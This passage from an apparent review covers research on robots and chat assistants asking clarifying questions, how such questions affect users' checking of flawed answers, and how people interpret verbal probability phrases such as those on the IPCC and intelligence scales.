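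The set-up explains some of this. Participants could replay the videos, so they had little need to request another demonstration, and the instructions encouraged them to refer to the objects on the table. The researchers also expected people to easily answer the kinds of question they themselves ask. That is only a guess, because a learner can easily ask about something the teacher has never thought about.

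### Answering a robot's questions

In the second experiment, 18 people taught three tasks to Simon, the humanoid robot that had earlier learned about paper shapes. The tasks were pouring cereal, adding salt to a salad and pouring soda. People guided Simon's arm through each task twice, asked whether it had any questions, and answered two. Simon asked label queries about the cereal, demonstration queries about the salt and feature queries about the soda.

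| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked smartest (of 18 people) | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Ranked easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean time to ask | 14.1 s | 7.4 s | 9.6 s |
| Mean time to answer | 3.3 s | 24.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Total | 17.4 s | 31.4 s | 16.7 s |

72% of participants thought the feature queries were the smartest, and the overall ranking for smartness was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Perceived smartness matters because people may not bother to answer questions that seem pointless. In another experiment with the robot Simon, teachers were much less likely to respond to questions about uninformative examples (Cakmak, 2012, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*).

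Most participants (56%) found label queries the easiest to answer, but the differences in ease between query types were not significant (p = 0.21). Participants also answered label queries the fastest, although Simon first had to perform the entire movement. Including that time, feature queries took about as long as label queries.

The average answer time for feature queries also includes people who did not understand them. Four participants had trouble with the first soda question and one with both, so the experimenter repeated it. None of them were native English speakers. Without these cases, the mean falls to 4.1 seconds, close to that for label queries.

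Each type of question went with a single task, so the experiment cannot show whether people were reacting to the question or to the task. The researchers also scripted all six questions. In one label query, Simon tipped the cereal box too early, so the answer was fairly obvious. A robot that chose its label queries by uncertainty would ask about more borderline movements, which are harder to judge. One participant found it hard to answer yes or no about a pour they described as close to correct but not perfect.

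Simon didn't learn from the answers in this experiment, but Cakmak later tested how useful each type of question was. Six volunteers spent five minutes teaching Simon to pour from one cup into another and five more teaching it to close a box. Simon asked them no questions. For comparison, the experimenter gave two demonstrations of each skill and spent the rest of the five minutes answering one type of question.

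Cakmak then checked whether the robot could carry out its learned skills in each of 50 arrangements. With demonstration queries, it could pour in all 50 and close the box in 96%. With label or feature queries, the figures were 94% and 88%. The skills the volunteers taught worked in only about 64%.

The evidence for differences between question types is weak because each type was tested on only one version of each skill. The gap between the volunteers and the experimenter is much larger, but it may have little to do with questions, because Cakmak reports that an expert who taught without questions did about as well as the robot did with them. The test also does not show whether a lay user's answers would have been as useful as the experimenter's.

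### Making a question answerable

People can answer a feature query only if they recognise the feature. In *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018) tested this with a robot that sorted groceries into four classes. The robot could measure 84 features of an object and its surroundings, including the object's colour and weight and the angles of the robot's joints. Ten people selected the features they thought the robot should use, ten crossed out those it should ignore, and ten chose example objects from which it could infer the useful features.

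When the robot had only 12 training images, it made the fewest errors with features that people had selected directly, which also beat automatic selection. The researchers had expected examples to work best, because they thought people might not find the robot's features intuitive. With 100 images, people's selections and the best automatic method performed about equally well. The significance tests treat 100 results from ten people as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty.

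In a follow-up survey, 48 people picked features for three other tasks. Their choices closely matched the features that earlier research had validated for playing Pac-Man and for steering a robot through a crowd. Their choices did not match the useful features for telling fire from smoke in thermal images, which included the skewness and entropy of pixel brightness. Bullard and colleagues counted a feature as chosen if at least half of the participants picked it, so the results describe the group's choices, and a single owner may choose less reliably.

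Wrong answers to feature queries can do lasting damage. *Analyzing the Impact of Different Feature Queries in Active Learning* compared free-speech, yes/no and ranking questions about which features matter, which people answered after teaching poses to a social robot. A person might name the body parts that define a pose, confirm that the left arm matters, or rank several body parts by importance.

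The robot used each set of answers to build a filter on the features it learned from. These filters could improve its accuracy, but when people gave inaccurate answers, the robot sometimes did significantly worse than if it had asked nothing. This could happen if a filter removed a feature the robot needed, since more examples would not bring it back. The researchers also built an extended filter, which kept the benefits of asking even when answers were inaccurate. This suggests that a robot should treat a user's answer about a feature as evidence that later examples can outweigh.

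Many features of a movement have no everyday name, but a robot can show them. One of Simon's soda questions was about the angle of its hand around a particular axis. It held the bottle at different angles and asked, "Should I keep this orientation at the start?" Cakmak later automated such questions. The robot replays the movement up to the relevant point, stops, and asks whether its position matters there. If the teacher says yes, it moves to several other positions and asks about each one, "Can it be this?" Some participants did not understand Simon's soda questions even though it demonstrated them.

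The person also has to know which object the robot means. Myagmarjav and Sridharan (2015), in *Incremental Knowledge Acquisition for Human-Robot Collaboration*, score a question by how many objects, x, fit its description:

Score = ½ × e^(−(x − 1)/2)

If there are three red objects on the table, asking about "the red object" scores 0.18, while asking about "the red object above the bottle" scores 0.50 if only one fits. Extra detail can make a question harder to follow, so the method limits descriptions to three pieces of context and prefers shorter ones when scores tie. The researchers tested this only in simulation, so they did not measure whether people found the questions clearer.

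Yes/no answers are easy for a robot to interpret, but they can lose information. One participant in the Simon experiment approved a way of pouring cereal and then wrote in the survey that it would work only with a full box. Another could not say whether Simon should pour soda from different heights, because it depended. Even so, 17 of the 18 participants gave plain yes/no answers to the label queries, and 15 did so for the feature queries. Some said they did not trust the robot to understand anything longer.

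Cakmak and Thomaz therefore recommend that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes" and "possibly". The robot could then ask what the answer depends on. However, people will only volunteer such answers if they know the robot accepts them.

### Whether the robot should show its guess

A robot can show what answer it expects by how it words a question. "Can I use either hand?" is neutral, while "I can use either hand, right?" implies that the answer is probably yes. Only 2% of the questions in the first Cakmak and Thomaz experiment ended with a tag like "right?", but the researchers suggest that robots could use such tags to show what they expect and how confident they are. A teacher who disagrees then learns that the robot has the wrong idea.

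Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) studied what a robot should add to a question to get more accurate answers in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*. The additions considered in this line of research are the context of the question, the system's guess, its uncertainty, and a request for feedback on what it used to make the guess. For example, a robot watching someone build with blocks might describe where it is looking, guess that the block is a cylinder, and say that it is unsure. According to Cakmak's summary, context and uncertainty both made answers more accurate, but to different degrees.

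*Ask The Right Question* (Goodwin, 2012) describes two later experiments by the same group with 48 Pittsburgh residents. A toy robot asked about the blocks people were using, and a mobile robot guiding people through a building asked for help finding a room. Participants were under time pressure and could ignore the questions. They needed context to answer correctly, and they took more care when the robot expressed uncertainty, although they did not seem to notice the uncertainty. The same combination of information worked best for both robots, and it worked better than the combination that experts in human-robot interaction had predicted would be best. Designers should therefore test the wording with users before settling on it.

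*Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (Rosenthal and Dey, 2010) extended the work to software agents. In one study, people labelled records of their own activities. In another, they sorted strangers' emails and judged when strangers could be interrupted. Someone who remembers what they were doing needs less context than someone reading a stranger's email, so the best wording for a question may depend on who is answering.

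These experiments tested guesses as part of a larger message, so they do not show whether a wrong guess misleads people. Experiments on suggestion test this more directly. According to Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, interviewers questioned people about a scene and mentioned objects that had not been in it. People questioned by a human recalled the scene 40% less accurately than those who heard no false details. The same script had no effect when a small humanoid robot delivered it.

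Children may be more susceptible than adults to a robot's suggestions. Bard describes an experiment in which robots suggested wrong answers to extremely easy questions. Adults did not follow the robots, but 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' suggestions. That figure is a share of the children's mistakes, not of all their answers.

The adults could easily see the right answers. Salomons (2018) discusses the theory that people weigh the truth against their trust in others and the pressure to conform. On this view, a robot's guess should influence people more when the answer is hard to see, as it often is with questions about preferences or unfamiliar objects.

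An invented example shows how this could hurt a learner. Suppose that a robot must choose between two labels for an object, and its guess is right 60% of the time. A person who looks at the object is right 80% of the time. If the robot shows its guess, the person accepts it without looking on 30% of the questions. Their accuracy is now

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 80% = 74%

With these numbers, showing the guess would help only if it was right more than 80% of the time. The guesses of a robot that asks when it is uncertain will often be much less accurate than that.

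The robot may also become overconfident if it ignores the fact that people sometimes agree automatically, because it will give each yes too much weight. If people always looked before answering, a yes would mean an 86% chance that the robot's guess was right. With some automatic agreement, the chance is only 75%. The calculation leaves out any benefit from the guess, such as showing the person what kind of answer the robot can use. A robot could get some of that benefit with less bias by asking a neutral question and revealing its guess only after the person answers.

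### Questions phrased by language models

Cakmak and Thomaz thought feature queries were the hardest type for a robot to phrase understandably. Language models should make this easier, because they can describe objects and features in everyday words. *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) tests a method that works with both language models and purpose-built models of meaning. When a request is ambiguous, the robot asks an informative clarifying question. In an experiment with users, these questions helped the robot find the right object on the first attempt.

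Some newer systems ask questions in forms that people rarely used in the 2012 experiment. The language-model robot that Ren and colleagues built in 2023 gives the user a list of possible actions, whereas only 4% of the questions in the experiment offered specific alternatives. A list works well when the robot has narrowed the choice to two bowls, but the user may settle for one of the robot's guesses when the right action is missing. When none of its options fits, Yuan and colleagues' robot asks the person to guide it, which is close to a demonstration query.

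The advice to name features fits the results of Merker and colleagues, whose robot learned more when it told people which feature to focus on. But that robot asked people to compare whole movements, so its questions were not feature queries as defined in 2012. These newer studies do not compare label, demonstration and feature queries, so the small experiment with Simon is still the main evidence on which type people find easiest.

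Better phrasing may also make people overestimate the robot. In the World Economic Forum's *This algorithm lets robots ask you a question if you've confused them* (2017), untrained people asked a robot to hand them objects. The robot was faster and more accurate when it asked questions only if it was uncertain than when it always or never asked. Its language processing was very simple, but participants thought it had abilities it lacked. A robot that can discuss any feature fluently could give a stronger false impression without having learned more about the task.

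## Clarifying questions from chat assistants

Cakmak and Thomaz had to script every question that Simon asked. A chat assistant can phrase a question about almost anything, but it can also answer almost any request without asking one, because its language model guesses the missing details. For example, it can recommend a hotel to someone who types "find me a hotel in New York for Saturday night" without knowing whether they want a quiet street or a central one. A clarifying question asks the user for such details before the assistant answers.

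### From an incomplete request to a question

To detect that a request is missing something, the assistant can list the details that a good answer depends on and check which of them the user supplied. It can also draft several answers and compare them. If half the drafts recommend a side street and half recommend Times Square, the request left the location open. This resembles query-by-committee, with drafts in place of hypotheses, and it has the same weakness, since all the drafts can share a wrong assumption, such as that the traveller is alone. *CLAIM* (2026) also uses a measure of the model's uncertainty to guide clarification.

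Then the assistant has to judge whether the answer would change its output. The traveller didn't mention their diet either, but that makes no difference to the choice of hotel. Information gain would count anything the assistant learned about the user, but this test counts only what affects the recommendation. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, applied the test by hand when they prepared an experiment on everyday decisions. GPT-5 wrote three candidate questions for each decision, two researchers rated whether the answers could meaningfully affect the recommendation, and the study used the highest-rated question. The hotel question offered a choice between a quieter place with more character but a longer walk with the bags, and a central one with traffic noise.

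Finally, the assistant can ask a question, make an assumption and say so, or offer alternatives. As an invented example, suppose 70% of users would prefer a hotel on the quiet street. A wrong recommendation takes the user a minute to read and correct, a question takes 30 seconds to answer, and a second hotel takes 15 seconds to read about.

| Response | What the assistant writes | Average cost to the user |
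|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Would you rather be on a quiet street or somewhere central?" | 30 s |
| Assume and say so | "I've assumed you want a quiet street, so I suggest this hotel. Tell me if you'd rather be central." | 0.3 × 60 = 18 s |
| Offer alternatives | "On a quiet street, I suggest this hotel. For somewhere central, I suggest that one." | 15 s |

Asking is worse here than guessing or offering alternatives, though it would be much better than guessing if the assistant were about to book a room that the user couldn't cancel. Offering alternatives works less well as more details are missing. If three details are missing and each has two possible values, the assistant would have to describe eight plans or ask three questions.

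The traveller in this example knows what they want. Other users may not have thought about it, or may not be able to list everything that matters to them, and a blank text box doesn't help them much. Zheng and colleagues point to work by Li, Tamkin and others on using language models to draw out preferences that people struggle to specify on their own. Merker and colleagues' robot did something similar when it named a feature that its teacher had neglected.

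A study of web search by Zou and others, cited by Zheng and colleagues, found that high-quality clarifying questions encouraged people to explore and improved their results, while low-quality ones hindered them. Another study they cite, by Jung and others, found that clarifying questions can increase users' trust and confidence but also demand more mental effort.

### How often assistants ask

People in conversation constantly check that they understand each other by asking questions, acknowledging what they hear and repeating it back. In 2024, Shaikh and others compared how often language models and people use these "grounding acts". According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, the models produced far fewer of them and tended to carry on as if both sides already understood each other.

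More recent measurements show large differences between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) analysed 300 sessions in which models worked as agents on tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, and could choose whether to ask questions.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
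| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

The researchers also supplied missing information at set points to see when it helped most. Information about the goal was most valuable about 10% of the way through a task, and both models that asked questions asked too late to benefit fully from it. Information about a task's inputs remained useful for longer.

More questions did not mean more success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the quality of questions may matter more than their number, since the models differ in many other ways. How often a model asks doesn't by itself show whether it asks too much, because that depends on how many sessions needed a question. A separate study by Pu and others, cited in the paper, found that GPT-5.2 asked too often and got the least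 from each question, while Gemini models asked too rarely. All three models in the table have successors, which may ask questions differently.

Even with the same prompt, models differ widely in how many questions they ask. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), three smaller open models received one prompt about cases where a plan might not fit the user's goal. Gemma asked two questions on average, Qwen four and Mistral six. Most of the questions were about how the plan fitted the goal rather than what the goal was, and fewer than 20% of Qwen's were purely about the goal. Asking about fit is sensible because a user can state a goal clearly and still receive a plan that misses it.

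### Developers' rules on when to ask

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. The first version (OpenAI, 2024) treated clarifying questions as part of a chatty style that was on by default. Developers could turn this style off with a setting for non-interactive use.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) lists a guideline that was in OpenAI's Model Spec by February 2025: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". A guideline is a weak default that context can override. That April, OpenAI (2025) connected asking with the damage a wrong guess can do. An assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files, so it should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate.

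OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly, the model should now disclose its assumption or ask instead of silently deciding. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying if the bank details have changed.

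The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the likely meanings if it can, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. The Spec therefore allows all three responses to the hotel request, and the model has to judge which one fits.

The model should sometimes check with the user even when a request is clear. Someone who asks for help with an angry email may regret sending it, and the model can raise this. But if it predicts that the user will change their mind, it should not act as if they already have. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

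An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may not need to ask. As KIberblick describes it, the new Spec limits this too, saying that the model should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference and must never let an inferred preference override the user's explicit instruction. Mowshowitz adds that the model should work remembered information into its answer silently or naturally where possible. This spares the user a question but hides an assumption that the question would have revealed.

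Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of these rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The rules describe OpenAI's aims, so they can't replace measurements of how often its models ask clarifying questions.

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's document is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's document. A user can check from one conversation whether an agent asked about changed bank details, but a model's good character is harder to check. Zheng and colleagues cite both companies' developer documentation for examples of assistants that have begun to ask questions before they answer.

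### Two questions or none

Assistants are usually encouraged to ask clarifying questions because the questions lead to better answers. Zheng and colleagues studied how the questions affect the person reading the answer. They recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment, choosing earbuds or planning a night in New York. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant responded, and the rest received the response straight away.

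Each scenario had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with an open preference. For a smart lock, the requirement was installation within one week, and the open preference was whether to install the lock yourself or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked about two of the three parts, then wrote a response with one paragraph on each part. The paragraphs on the two parts it had asked about followed the participant's choices.

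The researchers had prepared all the paragraphs in advance so that they could plant mistakes. Each person saw one response that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, a participant who chose to fit the lock themselves might get a paragraph that recommended doing so, but with a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. The product information was accurate, so people could find the mistake by comparing the response with the list of requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, only six found a broken requirement, and only one found a factual error.

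After reading each response, participants either accepted it unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed responses where the participant named the flaw | 38% | 30% |
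| "The assistant understood" what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the fall in named flaws (p = 0.14). People who answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and they spent about a third less time reviewing the response, not counting the time spent answering questions. Review time fell by a similar amount for correct responses, from 75.5 to 53.3 seconds, so it didn't fall only because people who missed mistakes had less to think about.

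When the assistant asked clarifying questions, acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct responses and 13 for flawed ones. People accepted correct responses 22 points more often than flawed ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. They were also happier with the assistant when it asked questions, but there is no visible sign that they became better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

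Some of the extra acceptance is an intended effect of the questions. When the assistant didn't ask, the response followed a preference chosen at random, so people had good reason to want changes even when it met every requirement. With questions, requests based on personal preference fell from 19% of responses to 11%, and from 18% to about 11% among flawed responses. So some people in the group without questions may have rejected a flawed response because they disliked the hotel, not because they noticed it was over budget. This is why Zheng and colleagues do not classify acceptance as overreliance or rejection as underreliance. It also makes the comparison between the groups weaker evidence that questions reduce vigilance than it appears from the acceptance figures.

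More worryingly, participants who answered questions accepted 60% of responses when the flaw was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in the part it hadn't (p = 0.019). They named the flaw in 23% and 37% of cases respectively (p = 0.019). Preference requests differed much less, at 9% and 13%, so taste can't explain most of this gap. People were less likely to object to a broken requirement if the same paragraph gave them something they had just asked for.

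Participants did not always reject the flaws they noticed. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each planted mistake and asked whether the participant had spotted it. In 24% of the cases where participants said yes, they had left the flawed paragraph unchanged. Some may have decided that the requirement didn't matter much, and others may have believed they had spotted the mistake only because the researchers had just pointed it out.

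The two groups' ratings of general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, yet 81% of the people who answered clarifying questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI.

How much the extra acceptance matters depends on how often the assistant is correct. If 90 of every 100 responses are correct and acceptance rises by the same amounts as in the experiment, users will accept about 13 or 14 more correct responses and one more flawed one. That is a good trade when choosing earbuds, but it might not be when choosing a lease with a large deposit. The same increases may not hold for such an assistant, because two-thirds of the responses in the experiment were flawed and people may check even less when they rarely find errors. The participants also didn't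 face the consequences of their choices, and people spending their own money might read more carefully.

### Why people might check less

Zheng and colleagues explain the results with grounding theory, which describes how people in conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. When a waiter repeats your order, you stop thinking about it. Similarly, a user who answers a question about installation and sees the answer reflected in the response has evidence that the assistant understood their preference, so checking the topic again seems unnecessary. But the assistant has not shown that the plan meets the deadline.

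This would explain why people felt less need to double-check even though their general trust in the assistant barely changed, and why they missed more flaws in the topics they had discussed.

Personalisation could produce much of the same pattern. The paragraphs on those topics matched the participant's own choices, while the remaining paragraph followed a random preference, so participants may have looked at it more closely because it didn't seem made for them. Familiarity might also explain the shorter review times, because participants had already thought about two of the three topics before the response arrived.

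The experiment can't separate the effects of grounding and personalisation, because the questions and the tailored answers always came together. Zheng and colleagues think both contributed. They suggest that personalisation largely explains where people accepted flaws, and that the feeling of having settled the matter explains the overall drop in checking. A further experiment could tailor answers to preferences people had stated days earlier, without asking anything again. If people still missed the flaws in the tailored paragraphs, the questions would not be the cause, and assistants that use memory instead of asking would have the same problem.

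### Keeping users alert after a question

Listing the user's requirements next to the answer is evidently not enough. The experiment's chat screen showed both groups the scenario and its requirements to the left of the conversation, yet people who answered questions still accepted about half of the flawed responses. Putting each requirement beside the relevant detail of the assistant's plan might work better, such as "installed within one week" beside "bracket arrives in two weeks", so that the user doesn't have to search for the conflict.

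Zheng and colleagues propose something similar, in which the assistant would mark which parts of its answer it personalised, which requirements it explicitly checked, and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They warn that simply labelling a topic as "covered" could make things worse by confirming the impression that it needs no more attention. They have not tested any version of the idea.

Another of their untested proposals is for the assistant to check the parts of its answer that concern the topics it asked about more thoroughly before showing them. This would require no effort from the user, and a second pass could catch mistakes like the planted ones, since finding them required only the response and the list of requirements. It would help less with a requirement that the user never mentioned.

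Cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a decision before they accept a machine's advice, has more evidence behind it than any other remedy. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and others in which it reduced overreliance. They also cite an experiment by Danry and others in which people judged flawed claims better when an AI system framed its explanations as questions. Participants in these studies had not just answered clarifying questions, so the effect may not carry over to people who have.

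In the smart-lock case, the assistant could follow its plan with a question such as "Does the delivery date meet your one-week deadline?" To answer, the user has to make a specific comparison, whereas "Are you happy with this plan?" would probably get a quick yes. But people tend to rate interventions like this less favourably, even when they help. A developer who chose designs by satisfaction scores would probably keep the two questions before the answer and drop the one after it.

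## How people read words and numbers for probability

An assistant that guesses a missing detail instead of asking can still tell the user how sure it is. It might say that a hotel is "probably" quiet, or that there is a 70% chance that it is. Psychologists call words and phrases such as "probably" and "almost certain" verbal probabilities. They have studied them for decades, mostly in forecasts, medicine leaflets and intelligence reports that people wrote for other people.

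### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, a US intelligence report concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked in the CIA office behind the report, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant. One had meant a 20% chance, another 80%, and the rest were in between.

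Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to give phrases for probability fixed meanings. They first listed eleven phrases and gave each its own odds, but the evidence in intelligence work was too rough to support such fine distinctions. So they started again from five levels of probability and found a phrase for each.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
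| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

"Words of Estimative Probability" keeps "possible" for events whose chance nobody could estimate, and bans "serious possibility". Its table of phrases and their percentages has gaps (no phrase covers a 15% chance), and Sherman Kent and his colleagues based it on their own sense of the words rather than on a survey of readers.

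Kent also noticed a problem with doubled phrases. "We believe" and "likely" each stood for about 75%, so a literal reader could multiply them and take "we believe it is likely" to mean 56%. Writers almost never mean this, and add "we believe" only to sound modest. Users could misread a chat assistant's "I think it's likely" in the same way.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought his table gave language a false precision. He conceded that many readers were poets too, and would miss an exact meaning however carefully he expressed it. The CIA's introduction to the essay says his efforts "did not prevail", although US intelligence has since adopted a scale with numerical ranges.

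### The numbers people give to phrases

The simplest way to measure how people interpret a verbal probability is to show them the phrase and ask for a number. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled studies that asked lay people to do this for health risks.

| Phrase | Average answer | Averages in different studies | Answers from individuals |
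|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | not reported |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | not reported |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |

People's average readings of probability words fall in a sensible order, and the studies report similar averages for "probable". An early CIA survey, reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, also found general agreement about that word and much disagreement about others. But a system communicates with one user at a time, and individuals differ greatly. At least one person took "very likely" to mean 20%. Some of the strangest answers may be mistakes, since a person who misreads "unlikely" as "likely" could easily write 85%.

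Probability phrases are also vague to each person who uses them. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes experiments in which people gave the lowest and highest probabilities that a phrase could stand for. The typical range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible". In another experiment, 20 people used 111 phrases to describe 11 probabilities on a spinning wheel.

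To capture this vagueness, psychologists use a membership function. For each probability, a person rates how well it fits the phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose that someone gives "likely" a rating of 0.5 at 60%, 1 at 70%, 1 at 80% and 0.5 at 90%, and 0 everywhere else. One way to summarise the phrase as a single number is to average the probabilities, weighted by their ratings:

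(0.5 × 60 + 1 × 70 + 1 × 80 + 0.5 × 90) ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 75%

According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews suggest that each person interprets probability words fairly consistently but that interpretations differ between people, though other studies dispute that individuals are consistent. If they are, a system with one regular user could learn what "likely" means to that person.

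### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses seven phrases for probability, each with an official meaning. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood them. They showed 223 people from a university community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel's authors meant. Some participants saw only the phrases, some could also open a table of the official meanings, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

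| Phrase | Official meaning | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | not tested | not tested |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | not tested | not tested |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | not tested | not tested |

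When the sentence didn't include a range, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same number. A quarter of participants thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Printing the range reduced the share of answers outside the official meaning from 53% to 41%, while having access to the table helped only slightly.

Surprisingly, many people still missed a range printed in front of them, perhaps partly because of how the sentences were worded. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as "it is very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue", and a reader who lost track of the negatives could have answered in the wrong direction. The scoring was also strict, since an answer of 89% for "very likely" counted as wrong.

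*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports the same pattern in a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words helped here too, raising the share of answers within the official meaning from 27% to 40%.

The panel's scale is unusually hard to use because its categories overlap. Under the scale, a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", but most people would assume that an author who wrote "likely" had decided against "very likely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* includes a comparison showing that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted the scale so that "likely" stops at 90%.

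In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the US intelligence scale, whose categories do not overlap, on 924 people. Each person read eight statements from intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writer meant.

| How readers could see the official range | Best estimates within it |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 64% |
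| By moving the mouse over the phrase | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people given a link to the table opened it, and fewer than half of those given the mouse-over reported using it. If an assistant explains its phrases on a help page, most users will probably never see the explanation.

Another approach is to fit the scale to its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used Americans' readings of four of the panel's phrases to set each boundary where people would switch from one phrase to the next. With membership functions, this gave 75–100% for "very likely", 40–75% for "likely", 15–40% for "unlikely" and 0–15% for "very unlikely". These ranges contained 50% of British and 45% of Australian readers' answers, compared with 27% and 25% for the official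 ranges. However, because the scale has only four phrases and none for an even chance, a system that followed it would call a 45% chance "likely", although the event would probably not happen.

### Why readers disagree about the same phrase

Part of the disagreement comes from what readers already believe about an event's base rate, which is how often such events happen in general. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986) reports experiments in which people gave higher numbers to phrases such as "possible" and "usually" when the event was more common. The numbers for phrases such as "rarely" shifted much less. Readers seemed to average the meaning of the phrase with the base rate. As an invented example, suppose an assistant says a train will "likely" be late, and a reader takes "likely" to mean 72% and gives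 that number and the base rate equal weight. The reader would estimate a 41% chance of a late train on a line where 10% of trains are late, and a 76% chance on a line where 80% are late. If the assistant had already used the line's record to make its estimate, the reader has counted that record twice.

People also generally give the same probability phrase a higher number when the outcome is worse. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that severity changed people's readings separately from the base rate, and Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, confirmed this in three studies designed to separate the two. One explanation is politeness. If a doctor softens bad news by calling deafness "possible", the patient may suspect that the real chance is higher.

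In the pooled health studies, people put a "rare" severe event at 10% and a "rare" mild one at 14%, which appears to show the opposite. But severe side effects are usually less common than mild ones, so the base rate may have lowered the estimate for severe events. A system that describes a serious mistake as "possible" could therefore alarm one user and reassure another.

Phrases also have a direction. "There is a chance that this is the right hole" draws attention to success, while "it is doubtful that this is the right hole" draws attention to failure, even if both mean 30%. Kent had seen the problem in his own table, where the phrase for a 30% chance was "probably not". He thought that a 30% chance of something important was highly significant, and that calling it improbable would make readers dismiss it. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many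 people endorsed a medical treatment when it was said to have "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was called "quite uncertain", although a separate group had assigned both phrases the same probability. So a system can choose a phrase with the right numerical meaning and still lead its user to the wrong decision.

People also agree less on what negative phrases mean. In the intelligence experiment, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

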